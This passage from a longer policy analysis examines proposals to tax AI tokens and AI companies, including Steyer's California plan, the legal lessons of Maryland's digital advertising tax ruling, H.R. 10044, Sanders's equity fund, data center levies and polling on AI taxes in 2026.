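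A city could also try to tax tokens. Local taxes for a specific purpose need two-thirds of the vote if officials propose them, but recent court decisions require only a majority if residents do, according to the California Secretary of State's *Limits Voters’ Ability to Raise Revenues for Local Government Services*. In November, voters rejected Proposition 43, which would have required two-thirds in both cases, Yu (2026) reported in *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could therefore pass a token tax for job training by a simple majority if residents gathered the signatures.

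### Schools and the spending limit

Two older constitutional rules could have diverted part of the revenue from Steyer's token tax. The first, Proposition 98, guarantees schools and community colleges a minimum amount of funding each year. In most recent years this has been roughly 40% of the tax revenue in the General Fund, the state's main account. If a token tax put $300 million a year into that account, about $120 million would go to schools and colleges. Steyer did want to fund education, but this money would go into ordinary school budgets, not retraining or public jobs.

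Lawmakers can direct a tax to a separate fund instead, but school districts sued in 2011 when the state moved sales tax revenue out of the General Fund. A constitutional amendment is safer, and the cigarette tax that Steyer campaigned for in 2016 was partly an amendment that exempted the revenue from the school funding guarantee. Exempting the token tax would have required 60% more signatures than an ordinary petition, and might have lost him some goodwill at the California Teachers Association, which had endorsed him.

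The second rule is a 1979 limit on how much tax revenue the state can spend, which rises with population and personal income. If revenue exceeds the limit over two years, half the excess goes to schools and half back to taxpayers. State deposits into a savings fund count as spending in the year they are made, so the limit applies to a wealth fund too. In a year when the state had already reached its limit, a $300 million deposit could force it to give $150 million to schools and refund $150 million to taxpayers. Most spending on buildings and other long-lasting assets is exempt, which would have favored the housing in Steyer's May plan over the fund. The 2016 cigarette tax avoided this limit too, through the same amendment.

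### The Maryland case

Federal law would have been a bigger threat to the tax than anything in California's constitution. The closest precedent is Maryland's 2021 tax on digital advertising, the first in the country. Maryland expected it to raise about $250 million a year for schools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Maryland Tax Court Voids Digital Ad Tax, Orders Refunds*. The tax took 2.5% to 10% of what large companies earned from online advertising in the state.

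Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock paid Maryland's digital advertising tax for 2022 and then sought refunds. On August 14, 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ordered the refunds, with interest. KPMG's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising services tax is unconstitutional* (2026) explains the court's reasoning, which starts with the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act.

Congress passed that law in 1998 as a three-year measure, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. It bans "discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if the state doesn't generally impose it on "similar property, goods, services, or information accomplished through other means." Maryland taxed online advertisements but had no statewide tax on advertising in newspapers, on billboards or on television. The state argued that online advertising was a different service because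 it relies on data to target people. The court decided that the purpose mattered most, and that all advertising tries to make an impression that leads to a sale.

Applying this to tokens means deciding what an AI model is similar to. Suppose a firm can have either a paralegal or Claude summarize a contract. The paralegal's work is untaxed, because California's sales tax doesn't cover most services. Both summaries would serve the same purpose, so a tax on Claude alone could be illegal under the Maryland court's reasoning. Steyer's own case for the tax was that AI would take over people's jobs. That argument would have helped the AI companies, because the tax is easier to call discriminatory the more closely AI's work resembles human work.

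*Ad Infinitum* (Megally, Wingfield and Enriquez, 2026) describes earlier court decisions that read the law more narrowly. An Illinois court let Chicago tax streaming services because it found that watching at home was not similar to using coin-operated amusements in public. In the case closest to AI, a Washington court found that access to a digital research library was not similar to research delivered by people. By that standard, an answer from Claude isn't similar to a paralegal's summary. The Washington view seems more sensible for AI, since a model differs from a paralegal far more than a banner advertisement does from a newspaper advertisement.

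California would find the tax harder to defend if purchased AI were compared with self-hosted AI. A bank that buys answers from an open-weight model over the internet is taking part in electronic commerce, but a bank that runs the same model on its own machines is not. A state that taxed only the first bank would be taxing the same service more heavily because it came over the internet, which is very close to what Congress banned. To be safe, California would have to tax self-hosted models too, and those are the hardest to tax, as described earlier.

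Megally and colleagues argue that a state can fix this kind of discrimination only by taxing the offline service equally, not by changing rates or exemptions. According to Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026), the Maryland court hinted at the same solution when it noted that a uniform sales tax on all advertising might have fared differently. California could extend its sales tax to all business services, including AI, but that would be a much bigger tax, and lawyers, accountants and translators would oppose it.

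### Taxing companies that work across state lines

The constitution also limits how states tax interstate business. Since *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* in 1977, the Supreme Court has upheld a state tax only if it meets four conditions:

1. The activity has a substantial connection with the state.
2. The state taxes only its fair share of the activity, which is called apportionment.
3. The tax doesn't discriminate against interstate business.
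4. The tax is fairly related to services the state provides.

A tax on tokens that Californian customers use should meet the first condition easily. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that a state can make a company collect sales tax even if the company has no office there.

Steyer never settled which tokens would count as Californian for apportionment. Suppose an AI company in San Francisco sells $1 billion of tokens a year, including $100 million to customers in California and $80 million to customers in New York. A 3% tax would raise $3 million under the customer rule described earlier and $30 million under the headquarters rule. If New York also taxed its own customers' use at 3%, the $80 million in New York sales would be taxed at a combined 6% under the headquarters rule.

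Courts ask whether a tax would hit interstate sales twice if every state passed the same law. A California tax on all sales by AI companies based in the state and all sales to customers in the state would fail this test. If New York had the same tax, a sale from San Francisco to New York would be taxed in both states, while a sale within California would be taxed once. A tax only on companies based in California would pass, but it would probably fail another test, which asks whether a state is taxing more than the value attributable to it.

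A rule based on customers has good precedents. In *Goldberg v. Sweet* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois tax on interstate phone calls that began or ended in the state and were charged to an Illinois address. The Court accepted that nobody could realistically trace every signal's path, and Illinois gave a credit to anyone who had already paid another state's tax on the same call. Tokens pose a similar problem because a customer rarely knows which data center processed a request.

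California already divides companies' profits in this way. Steyer's 2012 measure made most multistate companies calculate their Californian profits from their share of sales in the state, and sales of services count as Californian to the extent that customers receive the benefit there. The Texas firm described earlier has half its staff in California, so if all its employees used AI equally, the state could tax half of the firm's spending on AI.

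Maryland's tax met the first of the four conditions but failed the other three, mainly because its rates depended on a company's worldwide revenue. In the court's example, two companies each earn $10 million from digital advertising in Maryland. The one with worldwide revenue of $100 million pays $250,000 in tax, while the one with $15 billion pays $1 million.

Steyer's promised tax on "Big Tech," or "large AI companies" in the later wording, would have much the same flaw if the law defined a large company by its worldwide revenue. A threshold based on sales to Californian customers would be safer and would still cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

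California would have a better answer than Maryland to one charge of discrimination against out-of-state companies, because several of the companies that would owe the most token tax are Californian. The Maryland court noted that few local companies, if any, were large enough to owe that state's tax, so it fell almost entirely on companies from elsewhere.

Two other parts of the Maryland law raised First Amendment problems. The law exempted news organizations without defining news, and the court in Peacock's case objected that officials would have to judge what companies published. A token tax that exempted journalists would risk the same challenge. Maryland also barred companies from adding the tax to their bills as a separate line, but a federal appeals court struck down that ban in 2025. AI companies would therefore be free to show Californian customers how much of the bill was tax.

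The August rulings don't bind any other state, and observers expected Maryland to appeal, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026). Much of the commentary on them comes from law firms that help companies get refunds, so it may overstate the rulings' reach. But they do matter in practice in California. CalTax's *Court Strikes Down Maryland’s Digital Advertising Tax* (2026), from a group that lobbies against tax increases, calls them relevant to the state, where a bill to tax some online advertising failed earlier in 2026.

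Companies generally have to pay a disputed California tax before they can sue for a refund. If a case took four years, as in Maryland, and the state lost, a token tax that raised $300 million a year would leave it with $1.2 billion to repay, plus interest. If the state had spent the money on guaranteed jobs, it would have to cut other spending. Putting the money in a fund would be safer while the case was in court, because the state could use it to pay the refunds.

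### The executive order and federal preemption

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over those laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The order would not have canceled a token tax, because a president can't overturn a state law by order. It mainly targeted rules on how companies build and use AI, but a tax that applied only to AI would have been an obvious candidate for a lawsuit.

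To challenge the tax in court, the task force would still have needed a federal law or a constitutional argument, probably one from the Maryland case. Federal law usually stops companies from asking a federal court to block a state tax, but this rule doesn't apply to the federal government, so the Justice Department could have tried to stop the tax before California collected anything.

Congress has much more power here and could ban state taxes on AI outright. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, including taxes specifically on AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

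Whether a token tax survived would depend on the wording of any future ban. A law that blocked only state safety rules might leave taxes alone. A broader ban could resemble the model bill for state legislatures in the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025), which would prohibit any tax that applies to AI but not to equivalent software, and any tax on the computing power that AI uses. Such a law would prohibit every version of Steyer's proposal, but a state could still charge sales tax on all online software, including AI.

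### The 2026 election

California puts every candidate for governor in one primary, and the two with the most votes advance to the November election, whatever their party. The June 2 ballot had 61 candidates, according to Ballotpedia. With about two-thirds of the votes counted, the Democrat Xavier Becerra had nearly 27%, the Republican Steve Hilton had more than 26% and Steyer had 21%, CalMatters reported. The remaining ballots leaned Democratic, but Steyer didn't catch up. After almost a week of counting, Becerra had nearly 28% and Hilton roughly 25%, and the Associated Press projected that both would advance, according to the Times of San Diego.

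CalMatters' figures imply around 9 million total votes, so Steyer's 21% would be about 1.9 million. His $215 million campaign therefore cost more than $110 a vote.

Little suggests that AI policy decided the result. CalMatters attributed Becerra's rise to the collapse of front-runner Eric Swalwell's campaign. Swalwell quit in April after allegations of sexual misconduct, and establishment Democrats then moved to Becerra. Ballotpedia's summary of the main candidates' priorities doesn't mention AI for any of them, including Steyer, whose listed priorities were affordability, education and housing.

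This evidence is weak, because Steyer could have gained or lost some votes over AI without it becoming a main issue. His 21% doesn't show whether the token tax helped or hurt him, because he also ran on single-payer health care and the billionaire tax, and he bought far more advertising than anyone else. Mahan had also supported taxing AI companies, so voters who wanted that had two candidates to choose from, and neither advanced. To isolate the effect of the token tax, a pollster would have had to describe the same candidate to two groups of voters, mentioning the tax to only one.

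Becerra wanted AI to "supplement, not supplant" workers, a goal much more cautious than Steyer's plan. He could pursue it through workplace rules, which cost the state little. CalMatters noted in June that, in general, he had not proposed major departures from Governor Gavin Newsom's policies.

Voters elected Becerra on November 3 (Kuang 2026, *It's official*). He had nearly 60% of the vote on election night (Bradley and Fortin-Caldera 2026, *Xavier Becerra elected as California's next governor, AP projects*). According to CBS News, the race was about the cost of living, housing, energy and relations with the federal government. Neither finalist had campaigned on a token tax, so we can't infer from his victory whether Californians would approve one.

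### The billionaire tax and what followed

The same election gave a better idea of how Californians vote on new taxes. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion, mostly to fund health care. SEIU-UHW, the health care union behind it, expected it to raise $100 billion. Voters rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Hwang (2026) in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. Newsom opposed it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one.

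AI companies could afford a campaign on that scale, but they would have less reason to pay for one. The $378 million was less than 0.4% of what the billionaire tax was supposed to raise. A 3% token tax might raise $300 million a year, so the same campaign would cost more than a year of the tax. Heavy spending can also fail, as it did when tobacco companies spent about $70 million against the 2016 cigarette tax, which passed easily.

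Californians did indefinitely extend a higher income tax rate on people who earn more than about $371,000, to fund education, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) called the results "mixed signals" in *Tax the rich — sometimes*. A token tax resembles neither the billionaire tax nor the income tax, since it would fall on businesses' purchases. Like the income tax, though, it would apply to a yearly flow of money, so nobody would need to value assets.

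Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, a constitutional amendment that billionaires backed to block the wealth tax. It led by 2.6 points with an estimated 96% of the votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The amendment bans new state taxes on the ownership of personal property, which includes business interests, digital assets, intellectual property and other assets that produce income (GrowSF, *Annotated Legal Text*).

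The amendment shouldn't block a tax on the sale or use of tokens, because using an AI model is different from owning one. But it does close off some alternatives:

- California can't adopt a state version of Altman's yearly tax on the value of companies.
- It can't introduce a new state tax on owning AI chips or model weights, which would have been one way to reach companies that run their own models. The existing local property tax on business equipment continues.
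- It can't tax tokens that businesses used before the law took effect, apart from a narrow exception for emergencies.

A company that ran its own model might still argue that a tax on its use was a tax on the model itself. The amendment requires courts to interpret it generously, so the argument has some chance. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by basing the tax on the work the model did rather than on the value of the model or the machines.

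Proposition 41, also on the ballot, would have required the state auditor to review the programs a new special tax would fund before the tax could go to voters. Voters rejected it, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 41, which could have invalidated billionaire tax*. Supporters of a token tax could therefore still put it on the 2028 ballot without an audit of the jobs programs they wanted to fund.

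No prominent Californian politician appears to have taken up Steyer's token tax since the primary. Newsom, who will leave office in January, has called for public ownership of AI companies through a national fund. SEIU-UHW plans to try again to tax billionaires in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find money for health care, but it would first have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42. A token tax wouldn't require that, but on the estimates given earlier, a 3% tax would take about 90 years to raise the $100 billion the union wanted, even in the high case. The new legislature convenes on December 7, and Democrats could pass a token tax in the coming session without a public vote if two-thirds of each house and Becerra agreed.

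## April to December 2026: other proposals to tax AI

On August 6, 2026, three House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044). Like the plan Steyer released three months earlier, it would tax AI and spend the money on public jobs, but it would do so nationwide. Its main sponsor is Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California introduced it with him, and Ro Khanna of California joined two weeks later.

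A federal tax would avoid some of the problems a California tax faces. The Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts states, not Congress, and a firm can't escape a federal tax by buying its tokens through an office in Nevada.

### How H.R. 10044 would tax AI

The bill's stated purpose is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage," according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). But it is a percentage tax, so the number of tokens would matter only through their value. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, explains that a company would work out two amounts each year and pay the larger:

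- 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed
- 3% of what it was paid for AI services, plus the value of certain deals with related companies

These rates apply when unemployment is low. The tax would apply to companies that develop large general-purpose models, modify them or sell access to them, with exceptions for some research and nonprofit uses. PRIA mentions no exemption for households, so a family's chatbot subscription would presumably be taxed, unlike under Steyer's plan.

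Casar told the New York Times that taxing the larger amount would stop companies from "gaming the system" by changing the definition of a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. A percentage tax doesn't depend on how a company counts its tokens, so this reason would hold only if the tax were a fixed amount per token.

The token calculation would be more useful for AI that nobody pays for. Suppose a company called Larkspur sells $1 billion of AI services a year. It also runs a free chatbot and lets its own programmers use its models, and the tokens for both would have sold for another $800 million. The revenue calculation gives 3% of $1 billion, or $30 million, and the token calculation gives 2% of $1.8 billion, or $36 million. Larkspur would pay the larger amount.

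This depends on whether tokens that a company gives away or uses itself are taxable. PRIA refers to tokens "processed," which would include them. But the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens that companies "sell." If only sold tokens count, Larkspur's token calculation would be only $20 million, so it would pay the $30 million. The token calculation would then matter only to a company that sold its tokens for less than two-thirds of their market value. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) has a third version, in which only input tokens count. That would leave out more than half the value of the contract summary described earlier.

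### A tax rate tied to unemployment

Both rates would rise if U-4, a measure of unemployment, rose. The official unemployment rate, U-3, counts people who have no job and have looked for one in the past four weeks. U-4 adds "discouraged workers," who want a job and have looked in the past year but stopped because they think there are no jobs for them. If 48 people in a labor force of 1,000 are unemployed, U-3 is 4.8%. If there are also four discouraged workers, U-4 is 52 ÷ 1,004, or 5.2%.

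The starting rates of 2% and 3% apply while U-4 is 5.0% or lower, so the four discouraged workers would be enough to raise the tax if the national rate matched this town's. PRIA doesn't include the formula for setting the tax when unemployment is higher, but the cost to Larkspur of each added percentage point is easy to see.

| Calculation | Larkspur's tax with U-4 at 4.5% | Extra tax with U-4 at 7%, for each point added to the rate |
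|---|---|---|
| Value of tokens processed ($1.8 billion) | $36 million | $18 million |
| Revenue from AI services ($1 billion) | $30 million | $10 million |

U-4 is a reasonable choice for detecting mass layoffs, but it would miss many of the effects AI might have on workers. A laid-off designer who finds ten hours a week of work in a café counts as employed, as does a translator whose income has halved. A graduate who goes back to university because nobody is hiring isn't counted at all. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year for five years to study AI's effects on jobs, including lower pay and shorter hours, but the findings wouldn't change the tax rate.

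The measure also doesn't distinguish between causes of unemployment. If a housing crash pushed U-4 to 8%, AI companies would pay more tax because of a recession they didn't cause. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might cover another pandemic but probably not an ordinary recession.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, sees the tax as insurance. In the announcement from Casar's office, she says the tax "will raise little revenue" if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. This is only partly right, because although the rate would stay low in that case, AI could still become a huge business by making workers more productive, and 3% of its revenue would be a lot of money.

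Casar's office also argues that the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the payroll tax that a company avoids when it automates. At the starting rates, it would offset little of it. The firm in the earlier example, which replaces a $50,000 employee with $15,000 of AI, saves $3,825 in payroll tax. A 3% tax on the AI comes to $450, about an eighth of that. The rate would have to be 25.5% to offset the whole saving.

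### Open-weight models

H.R. 10044 has a special rule for open-weight models, which are the hardest to tax. The company that deploys the model would owe the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs.

This is more than Steyer's campaign offered on the problem, and it would spare a researcher or hobbyist running a model at home. But somebody would have to decide what a company was using the model for, a difficulty it shares with a tax on layoffs. A bank that stopped replacing people who left could say it had wanted a smaller staff anyway.

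The rule also favors self-hosting. If two insurers both used AI to help their staff and laid nobody off, the one that bought tokens would probably pay the tax through the price, while the one that ran an open-weight model itself would owe no tax. At 3%, self-hosting to avoid the tax would seldom be worth the trouble, but the advantage would grow if unemployment triggered a higher rate.

### The Work Protection Administration

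All of the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. Its initials are a deliberate reference to Franklin Roosevelt's Works Progress Administration (WPA), which employed more than three million people at its peak in 1938, building roads, schools and parks.

The old WPA hired people directly. The new one would instead award grants, for which states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits would compete. The grants could pay for work in 17 areas, including child care, housing, conservation and local news. Each job would have to:

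- provide at least 30 hours of work a week
- pay at least the minimum wage that applies
- include health insurance comparable to that of federal employees
- offer at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave
- consist mainly of work done by a person

PRIA's summary doesn't mention any test of whether the applicant lost a job to AI. That avoids the biggest gap in Steyer's jobs guarantee, the unclear meaning of "impacted by AI." A graduate who had never found a first job could be hired without proving why. But nobody would be entitled to a job, so a town that didn't apply for a grant, or didn't win one, might get nothing.

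The program would give priority to permanent jobs, but the tax would fall when unemployment does. If a city hired 100 child care workers during a slump, it would still have to pay them after the economy recovered and the tax rate dropped. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to training, which is much easier to scale back.

A 3% tax might raise roughly $2 billion a year from business customers nationwide, plus more from household subscriptions. This scales up the earlier guess of a few hundred million dollars a year for California. At the earlier figure of $77,740 per job, $2 billion would employ about 26,000 people. A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment would put about 1.7 million Americans out of work. Hiring them all would cost $132 billion, around twice the business spending on AI that the $2 billion estimate implies.

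If AI caused the layoffs, businesses would be spending more on it, but probably not enough for the tax to fund jobs for everyone laid off. Replacing 1.7 million people at $15,000 each would add $26 billion to AI sales. The tax rate would still have to exceed 100%, and at that rate many firms would stop automating. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) set the goal of creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. The tax couldn't meet that goal, but it could support a useful jobs program.

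### Where Casar's plan came from

In that essay, published on May 28, Casar described a tax based on both the number of tokens and the computing power used to train and run models, with a higher rate for big corporate users. By August he had replaced computing power with revenue, which is much easier to check. The essay already included an adjustable rate, an idea he took from the Universal Service Fund. The fund is a charge on phone companies that helps poorer households pay for telephones, and the government adjusts it every quarter to raise the amount it needs.

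Casar thought slowing AI down would be "a feature as much as a bug," because workers would have more time to adapt. He dismissed the worry about competition with China as a race to the bottom. He compared plans that rely on retraining alone to offering swimming lessons on the Titanic, which is a little unfair to sector-based training, since it has a better record than most alternatives.

Casar's plan resembles Steyer's. Steyer had promised an "AI Worker Protection Administration" on May 8, less than three weeks before Casar's essay. The similar names are weak evidence that one copied the other, because two Democrats looking for a public jobs program with a famous history would both be likely to think of the WPA. Casar's essay credits Roosevelt for the jobs program and doesn't mention Steyer.

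### Gates, Weinberg, Cuban and McMorrow

In August, Bill Gates, who had called for a tax on robots in 2017, called for one on tokens as well. He said that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and that the government would need new revenue if fewer people were working, Osmonbekov reported. A token tax suits the jobs now most exposed to AI better than a robot tax does, since a language model can answer a customer's email without a robot. Osmonbekov doesn't give a rate for the tax, so it isn't clear whether Gates wanted a fixed amount per token or a percentage.

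Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, proposed something closer to Steyer's March plan. She would tax commercial uses of AI and spend the money on apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Apprenticeships are a sensible use for a modest tax because they cost far less than guaranteed jobs and employers normally pay part of the cost. A Michigan tax would face most of the same legal problems as a California tax, though Michigan would have less reason to base its claim to tax tokens on where the AI company is located.

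DuckDuckGo founder Gabriel Weinberg argues in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* that the tax would be easier to start if collection began before there was agreement on how to spend the money. He would put the revenue in a "lockbox" and use it later to support displaced workers, for instance with longer unemployment benefits.

His approach has an advantage over Steyer's jobs guarantee because nobody would have to promise hundreds of thousands of jobs before knowing whether they were needed. But politicians might spend the money on other things. Federal trust funds normally lend their balances to the Treasury, which spends the money and must repay it later. If the lockbox worked the same way, future taxpayers would have to fund the payments to displaced workers.

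The next table compares three of these taxes on $1,000 of tokens, first at the price of a good model and then of a very cheap one. It uses the upper limit of Mark Cuban's proposal, the only one of the three that charges per token.

| Proposal | Rate | Tax when tokens cost $10 per million | Tax when tokens cost 20 cents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044, at low unemployment | 3% of revenue | $30 | $30 |
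| Weinberg | 10% of the price | $100 | $100 |
| Cuban | 50 cents per million tokens | $50 | $2,500 |

Weinberg's tax is the heaviest on expensive tokens, but Cuban's is 25 times heavier than Weinberg's on cheap ones. Bloomberg Government found in May that most plans to tax AI were "high-level and undetailed." Only one token-based plan, H.R. 10044, has since become a bill with a stated rate.

### Taking shares instead of cash

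Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a much larger transfer on June 18. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) would impose a one-time tax on "systemically important AI activity," which companies would pay in stock. The government would then own half of each company. The shares would go into a fund that would pay dividends to Americans and help finance education, health care and housing.

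A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, so an investor who owned 10% would be left with 5%. Altman's 2021 plan, which would have taken 2.5% a year, would need about 27 years to dilute the investor that much.

Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the companies that would pay. The legislative text seems to go further, covering any business with more than $200 million in receipts from AI activities. Thomson Reuters reports that these activities include AI data centers, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics and the sale of large models. Amazon and Google do several of these things, and half of either company would be worth far more than half of xAI.

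If the companies covered were worth $2 trillion, the fund would receive $1 trillion in shares. At 4% a year, it could pay out $40 billion, or about $118 per American. A 3% token tax would need $1.3 trillion in annual AI sales to raise as much. But few of the leading AI companies pay dividends, so for some years the fund might have to sell shares to make payments. It would also have all its money in one industry, whereas Norway's fund owns small parts of thousands of companies.

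Sanders's bill fits Steyer's argument that the public should "own some of this upside" better than Steyer's own tax did. The government would also get voting shares, which would give it a say in how the companies develop AI. However, officials would be regulating companies whose value they wanted to increase.

Sanders's proposal shows clearer signs of borrowing than H.R. 10044 does. Legal scholars who had proposed an equity tax on AI companies wrote in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that Sanders had "put our idea into practice." They have an interest in claiming credit, but their proposal came first, and its central feature, payment in stock, is unusual.

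Public ownership has supporters beyond the left. Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, though not necessarily one as large as 50%. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund, and Newsom a national equity fund. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes in them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. Mollenkamp wrote in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

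Amodei had warned the rich in a January essay, quoted by Roll Call, that they should support a good tax on AI wealth or they would get "a bad version designed by a mob."

### Taxing data centers

Several Democrats proposed taxing the energy used by data centers, where AI runs. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called for an excise tax on that energy, along with a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations. In August, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed a similar tax in H.R. 10102, which would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers with a capacity of more than one megawatt.

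A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so it would owe $8.76 million. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reported. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what American data centers used in 2023. The estimate looks low because companies have built many more data centers since then.

Electricity is much easier to measure than tokens. Existing meters count the power used for training and self-hosted models as well as for AI that a company sells. But they also count the power used for email, online banking and films, which have nothing to do with AI replacing workers. Like the FLOP tax described earlier, the tax on each AI answer would shrink as AI became more efficient.

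Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would instead tax the receipts of companies that operate data centers. The Finance Committee's Democratic staff described the tax in a draft paper on August 6 and asked for comments on how to spend the money. Wyden wants to give priority to people harmed by AI. An aide told Roll Call in June that he was interested in a wage-security program for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

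The paper doesn't set a rate. According to the Tax Foundation, the tax would exempt "small" data centers, companies' own IT departments, and data centers from before 2024, except those of the largest operators. Large customers would face a minimum tax, to catch those who arranged their business to avoid the main tax.

Wyden would also stop data centers from deducting the full cost of their equipment in the first year, as would S. 5054, a July bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. This would raise less than it seems to, because companies could still deduct the cost over several years. If a company buys $1 billion of equipment, an immediate deduction saves it $210 million in tax at the 21% corporate rate. Without the break, it might deduct the cost in equal parts over five years and save $42 million each year, for the same total. At a 5% interest rate, the delay costs the company about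 $19 million. The government would collect a lot more in the first year and somewhat less in each of the next four.

### Kelly's fund

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona was working on a fund before Steyer announced his. In a 2025 white paper, he suggested an "AI Horizon Fund" that might tax AI companies' windfalls, their profits from AI-powered advertising, or their heavy use of power, water and land (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Releases AI for America*). He turned it into a bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, in September 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

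The bill would tax digital advertising revenue, AI firms' "excess profits" and AI use "based on generated data," according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The last sounds like a tax on output tokens. If so, it would exempt the repeated input that makes up most of an AI agent's tokens, avoiding one of the worst distortions of a per-unit tax.

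Kelly's fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, so it could begin spending before the taxes came in, and would repay the money over time. It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. Somebody in California who had earned $1,200 a week would get $900, twice the state's 2025 maximum of $450. If the fund spent the $30 billion on nothing else, it could pay that extra $450 a week to about 2.6 million such workers for the full 26 weeks. The fund would also support small businesses and pay for training and jobs that depend on human judgment and personal contact.

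This seems to suit a sudden wave of layoffs better than Steyer's fund, which would have needed decades of deposits. But Kelly's office didn't tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise, so it is hard to know how long the Treasury would wait for its money.

Other members of Congress want to help workers without taxing AI. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, proposed a tax credit for companies that train their staff in subjects such as machine learning. It would cover 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee each year. A bipartisan group of senators wants to better track layoffs caused by AI and study a rapid retraining program. These proposals are much smaller, and the credit would not help people who had already lost their jobs.

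### Thirty-four taxes

Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, collected all of these approaches and many more in an October survey. He doesn't recommend any one of them there, but he had endorsed the jobs program in H.R. 10044 when Casar announced it.

| Group | Number of taxes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 10 | Operators, owners, investors and cloud companies |
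| Chips | 2 | Data center operators, importers and exporters |
| Data | 3 | AI companies, online platforms and data brokers |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and business users |
| Automation | 4 | Employers |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy people and heirs |

The fourth group includes the token tax, a tax on robotaxis and public ownership. Ramzanali lists both AI companies and business users as payers of the token tax. Steyer also never made clear which of the two would pay.

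He makes a strong argument for taxing something other than profits. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax, however much work their models take over. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft's effective federal tax rate was 2.4%, compared with the official 21%. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor.

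The Tax Foundation would rather tax the profits from AI than the investment behind it. Taxing profits does less damage in principle, since a tax on revenue can increase an unprofitable company's losses. But when some of the richest companies pay so little tax on their profits, a levy of 2% or 3% on revenue is easier to defend as a temporary substitute. It could be temporary because the AI companies may become profitable and the tax breaks partly delay tax, as with the data center equipment.

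ITEP adds that the right tax depends on whether its purpose is to spread wealth more fairly, pay for harm done by AI, or give the public a stake. Casar's bill is mostly meant to pay for harm, and Sanders's to give the public a stake. Steyer wanted one small tax to serve all three purposes.

### What the polls asked

Most voters seem to like the idea of taxing AI companies, although the published polls don't test a token tax directly. Ramzanali cites two:

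- In an October 2026 survey of registered voters in presidential battleground states, which the group Project 270 published, 64% supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.
- In a June survey by Justice Research Group for Working Families Power, a progressive organization, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers.

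He doesn't give either sample size. The June question would have raised support for the tax, because it pairs an unpopular payer with a popular use of the money. Someone might agree with it and still oppose a tax on every company that uses AI, including those that lay off no one. Neither survey covers all voters, and California is not a battleground state.

Common Dreams reported that the June survey also found 85% support for large retraining and apprenticeship programs, so the spending was more popular than the tax. In the same survey, 62% feared that AI would affect them or people close to them. In an August Gallup poll, only 27% worried that technology might make their own jobs obsolete in the near future. People appear to worry more about others than about themselves, which may limit how much they would pay to prevent the problem.

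Polls like these also measure opinion before anyone has campaigned against the tax. California's billionaire tax targeted an even less sympathetic group, and it lost after opponents spent $378 million.

### Prospects in Congress

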